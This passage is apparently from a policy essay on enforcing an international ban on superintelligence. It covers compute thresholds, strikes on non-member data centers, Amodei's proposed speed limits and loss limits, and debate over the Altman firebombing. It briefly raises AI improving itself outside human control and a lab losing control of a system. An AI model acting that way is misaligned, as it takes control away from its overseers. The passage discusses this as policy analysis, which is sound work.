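At the draft's assumed speeds, 10,000 H100s need nearly four months to perform 10^26 operations. Three years later, 100 of these chips could train an equally capable system in about 54 days, and 16 could do it in 11 months. By then the rule would cover well-funded university laboratories and small companies. After six years, a single H100 would need 25 days and a home computer with enough memory would need two and a half to eight months, so watching large data centers would no longer be enough to enforce the rule.

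The rate of algorithmic improvement matters a great deal, and estimates of it vary. An older study put it at about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16-fold to 60-fold a year by tracking how much less compute later developers needed to match a capability level that others had already reached. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that some of the early models were unusually inefficient, which made the later ones look better than they were. Each case in the table starts from a ceiling of 10^26.

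| Yearly gain in efficiency | Ceiling after three years | Time 16 H100s would need to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 7.4 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 11 months |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^22 | 18 days |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 | 8 hours |

Chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year as it did the year before, so the cost of a dangerous training run would fall faster than the number of operations it requires.

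A ceiling of 10^26 training operations would already miss many AI models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI safety law. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

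In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking computation. Another user replied that it covered most of the models, not all, so Anthropic's strongest may have used more. The draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations would still have stopped a run of 10^26. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers could train an equally capable model with only 10^24 operations in about two years and seven months, and the ceiling would have to fall too.

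This is why the authors want to restrict research. One of them, Peter Barnett, examined 36 improvements used in two well-known models in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), and concluded that limits on computing power alone were unlikely to slow such improvements much. If the authors are right that 10^24 operations is a safe ceiling now, and progress is sixfold a year, then in about three years and four months a single H100 could train a dangerous system in a month. If the research rules cut progress to 20 percent a year, reaching that point would take almost 33 years, slightly longer than Yudkowsky's lowest estimate of how long safety research might need.

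So a ban could leave home computers alone for decades, but only if it controlled research very successfully. If the research rules failed, governments would have to inspect ever smaller machines or let the ban lapse. The authors admit that consumer computers could eventually become dangerous, but they doubt that anyone could monitor them and write that trying would be morally undesirable. The plan would need Matthew Barnett's police state if its research rules failed and governments still insisted on enforcing the ban.

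The longer governments wait, the harder it becomes to enforce a ban without intrusive surveillance. The authors judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research themselves. AI has since taken on more of the work of improving algorithms, as McCandlish noted. A government can interview a human researcher, but to stop a model from doing forbidden research, it would need to know what people ask the model to do. Some companies already scan requests for signs of weapons work. Requiring such scanning everywhere would affect far more people than a chip register would.

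*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) observes that Yudkowsky and Soares argue much less fully for an immediate treaty than for the danger itself. The falling ceiling gives them a good argument for starting soon, since an early ban could rely more on monitoring large data centers and less on watching people. The falling ceiling also means a 2025 estimate of how intrusive the ban would be may already be too low.

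### Countries outside the agreement

The authors' main model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has 191 members, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with cameras, seals and visiting inspectors. Enforcing the treaty has not required a police state, partly because reactors have so few owners. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the treaty and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and tested one in 2006.

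Four additional nuclear powers in half a century is a tolerable record for the nuclear treaty, but a similar record would make a ban on superintelligence a complete failure if a single superintelligence can kill everyone. The draft therefore goes further than the nuclear treaty by asking members to help stop non-members, or at least not to obstruct others' efforts to stop them.

Before using force, members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. This could be very effective, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC depends on, though China is developing its own suppliers. For a libertarian, refusing to trade is much better than bombing, and Soares had imagined a similar boycott of uninsured developers. The refusal would still involve coercion,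 because governments would be forbidding their own companies to sell.

If trade restrictions, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council failed, members could sabotage or bomb the facility. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attackers would have to explain publicly what they were destroying and why, stop once the danger was over, and take no territory. These are real limits, and the op-ed had none of them. In an emergency, however, members could attack without trying the other measures first.

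The safeguards are weaker than they look. An executive council, initially only the United States and China, would review each strike afterwards. Its decisions require consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. A government that exceeded them for another reason, such as training a model to translate documents, could still qualify as a target.

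A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and the others could still attack it later. In practice, a country that left the council would still be bound by the ban. Yudkowsky would regard this as unavoidable.

Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Yudkowsky cited as a precedent for such a strike, fits his proposal less well than he suggested. He had in mind treaty members attacking a non-member, but Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Iraq had joined and accepted inspections. The bombing killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician, and the Security Council unanimously condemned it.

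The attack's effect on Iraq's weapons program is disputed. Israel destroyed the reactor, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But *Revisiting Osirak*, a 2011 study by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons program. Although that program had to follow a slower and more difficult technical route, the study concluded that Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a bomb a decade later.

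A country that lost a large data center might respond the same way, by spreading its chips among small hidden sites. Training across many sites is difficult, which is why the draft prohibits research into making it easier. A coalition that controlled the chip supply could also make lost chips very hard to replace. But if better algorithms kept reducing the number of chips needed, each strike would become less useful against a country that had learned to hide them.

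The authors also cite the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Iran was also a member of the nuclear treaty, so neither case shows members enforcing a ban against a country that never signed. The wartime attacks on data centers that Hall described are weak evidence about enforcement, because a country that wants to damage its enemy's economy can bomb any large data center, while one enforcing a limit on training has to know what the chips are doing.

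### Proposals that use force differently

Some proposals would keep the threat of sabotage without a worldwide ban. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, described "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one great power tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first with a cyberattack and eventually by bombing data centers. Each country would hold back because it expected this response. The paper argued that this situation largely existed already, and that governments should make it more stable by agreeing on how to respond to a threat and by building data centers away from cities.

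This plan has an advantage for libertarians because a government acting to prevent its own subjugation is closer to ordinary self-defense than a coalition enforcing rules on the world. Keeping data centers away from cities would also protect some of the innocent neighbors Nozick worried about. The plan would not require every country to stop training large models, although it calls for close tracking of advanced chips.

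But each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far. It might have to judge whether a new data center was part of a bid for dominance or served ordinary commerce, and a mistake could start a war. Deterrence is also aimed at countries that want to win, and it does much less to prevent a laboratory from accidentally losing control of a system it believes is safe. A rival could notice preparations for a very large training run, but it would have trouble detecting a better algorithm run on chips already in use.

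Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for much less. Anthropic's chief executive calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes a law with five elements:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access like an employee's.
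4. Speed limits would prevent AI from improving itself without human control. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.
5. The government could slow the frontier, including by blocking a training run it considered too risky.

Such a law would apply to a few companies, whose managers could foresee what it required and avoid penalties by complying. It would not require the registration of university clusters or threaten foreign technicians, so it fits Yudkowsky's idea of lawful force fairly well. Abroad, Amodei relies on export controls and negotiation with China. The United States and China have already set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

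On Yudkowsky's premises, Amodei's plan is far too weak, because a 90-day wait is less than a hundredth of the 30 years that safety might take. Someone who puts the danger at 5 or 10 percent could reasonably prefer the plan, because it might remove some of the risk with a small fraction of the burden. The plan would also regulate Amodei's competitors, which invites Andreessen's complaint about bootleggers. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought the prospects for legislation might improve when Democrats took control of Congress in January.

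OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit that would not have to fall as algorithms improved. During the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their systems better. A company with a more efficient algorithm would reach the limit sooner but would still have to stop there. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage, when developers reward it for solving problems. Inspectors would also have to measure loss inside the laboratory, which could work for companies that cooperate but would not help find a secret project.

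### Keeping the exception narrow

Libertarians who accept emergency powers usually want an end date, but the draft agreement has unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. The paper presenting the draft suggests conditions for lifting the ban, which the op-ed did not: several years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, protection against misuse, and a cautious project under worldwide monitoring. But it adds that leaders might also want to solve unemployment or the concentration of power first. Governments could use either as a reason never to lift the ban.

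An end date does not help much if the person with the power can extend it. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that emergency powers should lapse unless the legislature renewed them by majorities of 60, then 70, then 80 percent. This is a good safeguard for most emergencies, but once the threshold reached 80 percent, slightly more than a fifth of one legislature could end an AI ban that might be keeping everyone alive.

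It would be better to treat the ban and its enforcement powers separately. The limit on training could stay until a legislature repealed it, while powers to search buildings, question researchers and scan people's requests to AI models lapsed every year or two unless renewed. If legislators failed to renew one of these powers, enforcement would weaken, but large training runs would still be illegal and large data centers would still be easy to see. The draft already treats one power this way. The head of its technical body can tighten the limits alone in an emergency, but the change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it.

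Courts could also restrain the authorities, though the draft doesn't create one where companies and researchers could appeal. American judges have sometimes resisted claims of emergency. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized less than two months earlier. But in 1944 it had upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, accepting the military's account of the danger. Judges are much better able to assess whether a warehouse probably contains 200 unregistered chips than to question an official estimate of the risk of extinction, so legislators should define offenses by things a court can check.

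This protection would also be uneven. China's courts answer to the Communist Party. The draft lets a researcher's own government supervise interviews by foreign officials to prevent misconduct, but this does little to protect a researcher who fears that government. The whistleblower provisions would help such a researcher more, because they require members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

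The limit on scope may be the hardest to keep. Under the draft, the technical body must pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments, including declarations, inspection results and monitoring data. It has to keep trade secrets confidential, but no article forbids either government from using the information against a political opponent or a tax evader. A national law could make evidence from AI inspections inadmissible in cases unrelated to the ban and punish officials who misused it. The same law could require a public vote before the chip limit was lowered below 16.

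The law could also forbid inspectors ever to search or monitor computers in private homes. This limit would not weaken the ban as long as dangerous training needed large clusters. If better algorithms made home computers sufficient, the government would have to let the ban fail or openly ask the legislature for the power to enter people's homes. Yudkowsky's premises would favor granting that power, because a single failure would defeat the ban's whole purpose. A libertarian who refused would be accepting some risk of extinction to keep the state limited, and would need to believe that the risk was small or that the searches would not work.

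## If catastrophe justifies force, why only by states?

Most people who accept an exception for catastrophes assume that only governments may act on it. A libertarian who holds officials to the same moral rules as everyone else needs an argument for that limit. Nozick thought that a protective agency has only the rights its members transfer to it. On that view, a government may stop a dangerous training run only if individuals already had the right to stop it, so an exception that permits the government to use force seems to permit individuals to use it too. The self-defense argument that a commenter offered Soares raises the same problem, because it starts from what one person may do to a dangerous neighbor.

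Yudkowsky rejects private violence over AI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he expected fellow libertarians of the old school to roll their eyes and insist that there is "no deep moral difference" between the state's force and anyone else's. He answered that lawful force, unlike private violence, is predictable and avoidable. He also argued that private violence could not prevent extinction, whatever one thinks of its morality.

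### The charge that the op-ed called for violence

Critics were accusing people worried about AI of advocating violence even before TIME published the op-ed. In February 2023, Yudkowsky complained of a campaign to "FAKE the story" that they were advocating it. He then had to explain that by "violence" he meant individuals initiating force. He did favor, in principle, police or even military action to shut down laboratories working on superpathogens.

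Mowshowitz wrote that April that the loudest people online described the op-ed as a call for violence, and that many repeated the false claim that it proposed nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky had made that mistake easier in a podcast interview earlier in the year, when he wondered aloud how the United States and China might come to sign a treaty under which both would use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a GPU cluster. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* who brought up the remark noted that Yudkowsky had since withdrawn it.

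Mowshowitz argued that a call for violence ordinarily means urging unlawful attacks, a war or some other specific, imminent violent act. The coalition would threaten airstrikes to deter anyone from building the data center, much as police are willing to shoot bank robbers to deter robbery. If every proposal backed by force counted as a call for violence, so would a call for a new tax. A strict libertarian might accept that conclusion, but then calling this proposal violent would not show why it was worse than a tax. The important difference is that bombing another country is an act of war. The op-ed asked governments to be ready to start a war, though it did not urge them to start one now.

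Mowshowitz also described two accusations that believers in AI risk had faced for years. Critics said that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would turn to assassination, so peaceful believers must be insincere. They also said that warnings like theirs would get somebody killed, so believers who spoke plainly were to blame for future attacks. By his account, the writer Mike Solana made both accusations at once. The two can be consistent, since an insincere leader might have sincere followers. But a believer could satisfy a critic who made both only by keeping quiet, and neither accusation bears on whether AI is dangerous.

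The accusation of insincerity makes sense only if violence would help. Yudkowsky compared believers in AI risk to people in 1945 who thought that if every country got nuclear weapons, somebody would eventually use them. Nobody expected them to prove their sincerity by attacking the owners of uranium mines, because that would not have stopped countries from wanting the bomb. They worked for international controls instead. He also argued that killing puppies won't cure your child's cancer, however certain you are that the child has it.

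One reader thought the puppy analogy didn't reflect how an attacker reasons, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas the head of an AI company has some influence on AI. The reader suggested comparing the attacker to someone who attacks smokers to keep a daughter's cancer from returning. This comparison is fairer, and it shifts the argument to whether removing one contributor would change the result.

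### Force that people can foresee and avoid

By Yudkowsky's account, lawful force comes from a short list of licensed sources, such as a country, state, county and city, whose rules ordinary people can learn, so they know that nobody will shoot them if they pay their taxes. He did not claim that this makes force gentler ("A bullet doesn't make a smaller hole") or always just. A law may take two-thirds of a peasant's harvest, but the peasant can stay safe by obeying it. In 2023 he allowed that one could make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who led an armed raid in 1859, but he would not endorse shooting a city councilor over housing rules he considered wrong.

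Libertarians have their own reason to care about predictability, since Nozick allowed bans on acts that leave people living in fear. If anyone who feared AI could attack anyone who worked on it, thousands of people would live in fear, and so would anyone in another field whose work a stranger considered a threat to the world.

A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepted that predictable punishment is better than chaotic vigilantism but denied that only states can provide it. The reader argued that Parliament's force against King Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because it upheld norms the king was violating, not because Parliament had been part of the state. States can also be unpredictable, for instance when officials make exceptions to their own rules. The reader concluded that people without recourse will try to defend themselves, and that nobody should hope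 they will all hold back.

The example shows that a body other than the recognized government can sometimes use force by public rules, but it doesn't justify force by a lone attacker. Parliament debated openly and claimed to represent others, while a lone attacker makes the rule, judges the case and carries out the sentence. People who fear AI may lose the political argument, but they still have recourse in a country where they can vote, sue and lobby legislators who are already writing bills on superintelligence.

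Nozick gave a related reason why a state may stop private enforcers. He argued that people may resist anyone who tries to punish them by an unreliable or unfair procedure, and that their protective agency may forbid such procedures on their behalf. A person who decides alone that an AI executive deserves to die is using an extremely unreliable procedure. This objection applies even if the attack would work, and a libertarian can accept it without believing that officials have special moral powers. It also requires a government that uses force to have a reliable procedure.

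Many governments don't use force lawfully in Yudkowsky's sense. A reader from Russia at first found his distinction between lawful and unlawful force very unintuitive, and realized the next day that this was because of living there. The reader described laws so broad that everyone breaks them, which lets officials punish whomever they choose while claiming to follow the law. Yudkowsky had limited his account to a "high-functioning ideal state," but his ban has to cover Russia and China too. The reader also said that the Russian government had ordered technology companies to block customers who used software to get around its censorship, and that the companies had started to do so. A ban might therefore work in such a country even if the force behind it weren't lawful in Yudkowsky's sense.

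A strike on a country that never joined the treaty is the hardest case for his distinction. Yudkowsky imagined North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips and building an unmonitored data center. He thought diplomats should sincerely tell its government that it was terrifying the United States and China, and that conventional weapons would destroy the data center unless North Korea shut it down. He doubted that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but would support the strike despite that risk.

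Such a warning would make the strike predictable, and the government could avoid it by complying, but the same is true of violence by a gang that announces its prices and never hurts anyone who pays. On Yudkowsky's account, a state differs from a gang because its force comes from a licensed source, and a country outside the treaty has given the coalition no license. Citizens who dislike a law at home can usually vote against it or challenge it in court, whereas a foreign government would have no vote in the coalition and no court to hear its case. The people who might die in a nuclear reprisal would have even less protection, because they could not avoid it by complying.

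Warnings can also fail. Yudkowsky cited the view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook polite British diplomacy for weakness. A reader replied that Hitler had consulted his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had convinced himself that the British were bluffing. According to the reader, Ribbentrop had the embassy in London supply translations from pro-appeasement newspapers. If that is right, plainer wording might not have helped, because the problem was an adviser who told Hitler what he wanted to believe. A coalition could announce its terms clearly and still surprise a dictator with such advisers.

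### Whether private violence could work

Yudkowsky's other answer, which doesn't depend on who is licensed to use force, is that individual attacks wouldn't prevent superintelligence because companies, researchers and data centers are all replaceable. If one researcher died by accident before making a discovery, he argued, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. He asked critics whether news of his arrest for attacking an AI company would convince them that superintelligence would never happen, and reported getting blank stares.

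One reader doubted that the leading people and companies were so easy to replace, since Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had spent heavily and still failed to catch up. Another answered that China was perhaps one or two years behind, so stopping the American leaders would mostly delay the outcome. The second reader also expected attacks to weaken the safety teams inside AI companies and make a treaty harder to reach.

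A delay could still be valuable if governments used it to agree on a ban. Yudkowsky therefore needs to show that violence would lose the movement more time than it gained. He argued that violent factions lose the sympathy of the public and politicians. He also thought it sensible for society to penalize a movement that appears to benefit from violence, because otherwise its leaders could send assassins and disown them. His argument is plausible, but it is a claim about political effects and is weaker than saying that violence could not help at all. A reader made the same distinction and worried that someone considering violence would notice the overstatement.

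Yudkowsky wrote that statistics favor movements with nonviolent doctrines, especially in countries with functioning police, but he cited no statistics. The best-known comparison, by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covered 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. But most of these campaigns sought to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence, which is quite different from persuading rival powers to restrict an industry.

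His readers disputed the general claim. One pointed out that former members of the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, now hold university posts. Others answered that the members' careers were little evidence of whether they had achieved their political aims. The American and Russian revolutions succeeded by force, but neither country had modern policing at the time. The first reader also suspected that the history is biased, because violent movements that win can later excuse or hide what they did.

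Another reader, who had reviewed the research on protests, was roughly 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work, 40 percent that they backfire and 90 percent that peaceful protests work. The reader found no good direct evidence on movements that combine violent and peaceful protest, and was unsure how far laboratory experiments apply to real politics. A critic added that scholars would be reluctant to publish a paper finding that violence works.

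A one-in-five chance that the usual view of protests is wrong doesn't mean violence is that likely to stop superintelligence. In research on protests, a violent protest might count as successful if it made people more sympathetic to its cause. Stopping superintelligence would require the United States, China and every other capable country to maintain a ban for decades, and it is very hard to see how scaring a few executives would bring that about.

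### If it did work

Some people took Yudkowsky's argument as purely tactical and asked whether he meant that terrorism would be worth it if it were practical. He answered that he had not said that, and linked to an essay he wrote years earlier, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)." There he argued that people evolved to seize power while sincerely believing they were serving their group, so anyone who concludes that a terrible act would serve the greater good should suspect the reasoning, even if they can't find the mistake.

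So he does have a reason for restraint that would still hold if violence seemed likely to work. But officials are human too, and a president who concludes that bombing a foreign data center would save the world should be just as suspicious of that conclusion. Public rules and the need for several governments to agree would give officials some protection against self-deception that someone acting alone would lack, as long as the governments don't all make the same mistake.

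Yudkowsky put the practical argument first partly because he wanted an answer that worked for everyone. He thought good people might accept that such attacks are wrong, but that others would find this unconvincing. One reader was still uneasy, saying that ordinary people become nervous when a long argument about effectiveness replaces a simple statement that terrorism is wrong, because they can't tell what the speaker might argue for next. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, said simply in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that such violence "would be immoral even if it were effective."

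For someone who believes in side constraints, the futility argument is more about rights than tactics. On a threshold view, a right gives way only when overriding it would prevent a catastrophe. An attack that leaves the danger unchanged does not meet that condition, so it remains an ordinary violation of the victim's rights. The same test applies to states, so a coalition that bombed one data center while similar ones kept running elsewhere could not appeal to the catastrophe exception either.

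### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Federal prosecutors say that on April 10, 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a firebomb at Altman's San Francisco home, then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) lists two federal charges: attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. State prosecutors added two counts of attempted murder and one of attempted arson, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

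The federal complaint quotes the man writing about "our impending extinction." Prosecutors say police found him with a document that urged the killing of AI executives and admitted an attempt on Altman's life. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, as Rodriguez reported in Newsday, and his lawyer called the charges excessive. At a July hearing, covered in ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the lawyer said his client had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19.

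Campaign groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that PauseAI and a separate group, Stop AI, both said he had never been a member.

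Some people in Silicon Valley quickly accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The RealClearMarkets opinion piece *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) blamed "AI doomers" as a group. Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric." Casey Newton replied in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* that AI executives had used the same rhetoric for years. In 2015 Altman had called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." In 2023 he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

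If the allegations are true, the man's fear of extinction was probably part of his motive. That doesn't show where he got the fear or why he acted on it when nearly everyone else who shares it does not. Federal prosecutors did not mention the op-ed or its author when they announced the charges. Illness and belief could both have played a part, and neither side of the argument over rhetoric has shown how much each contributed.

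Yudkowsky accepted that leaders who warn of extinction must ask their followers to stay peaceful, and pointed out that they do. He thought no one could expect them to succeed every time, because mental illness is so common. He argued that if nobody could discuss a danger because a disturbed person might react violently, everyone could die of it without having tried to stop it. The same argument applies to warnings about a pandemic or a nuclear war, and a libertarian who defends free speech has little reason to reject it.

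### The debate over the wording

Days after the attack, the podcaster Liron Shapira invited critics to argue that people like him had called for violence. John Alioto, an AI engineer who has worked with Microsoft and Google, accepted, and Shapira published a transcript of their exchange as *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* Shapira puts the chance that AI ends humanity's future at about 50 percent, but Alioto thought Shapira had no sound way to derive such a number.

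Alioto called the op-ed's sentence about airstrikes violent rhetoric that unstable people could misunderstand. He noted that believers claim to foresee a long chain of events from today's AI to the end of the world, yet call it absurd to think talk of airstrikes might encourage an attack. But he repeatedly said that Yudkowsky was not responsible for anyone else's crime. He also said that such misreadings had "actually occurred," but he admitted that he knew nothing about the suspect's beliefs, so he had no evidence that this attack was an example.

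Shapira answered that any serious law has a violent last resort. He imagined every country but one agreeing to ban chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and imposing sanctions on the one that refused. He saw the treaty as the main point and the airstrike as almost incidental. He also said a vaguer demand might fail because governments could be satisfied with a treaty whose only penalty was a fine of a billion dollars a year. A country that expected to get rich from superintelligence would pay it.

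Alioto then pointed out that the op-ed's threat extended to countries that had never signed. He asked whether the coalition would bomb Paris if France stayed out and built a large data center there. Shapira partly conceded the point. He said that if only the United States and China made the pact, attacking other countries would be "an internationally lawless thing to do," and he was sympathetic to the view that it would be excessively violent. He thought it fair to say that Yudkowsky should have required many more countries to join. This concession matters more than their argument over what counts as "violent rhetoric," because even a defender of the op-ed doubted whether some of the force it proposed would be lawful.

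At the end, Shapira asked about the common claim that anyone who puts a high probability on doom should call for violence. Alioto first called this "absolutely valid." When Shapira explained that he meant condoning attacks like the one on Altman's home, Alioto rejected it categorically. Both men therefore agreed that a person can expect a catastrophe, want governments to prevent it by force, and still oppose private attacks.

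Alioto would have accepted the op-ed if Yudkowsky had asked for "sufficient enforcement" or even "military intervention" instead of an airstrike. Alioto acknowledged that an airstrike might still have been one of the measures used. The softer wording might have given an unstable reader less to use as a justification for violence, though nobody has shown that it would have prevented an attack. It would also have left a government outside the treaty less sure what to expect, and Yudkowsky's defense of lawful force depends on people being able to foresee it.

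But Alioto also wanted the op-ed to say which countries had to agree, what would happen to allies, and how the coalition would treat civilian sites. TIME had given Yudkowsky one day to write the piece, and he thought he had worded the part about airstrikes quite carefully, but he left those questions open. A government could learn from the op-ed that its country might face a strike, but not who had the authority to order one.
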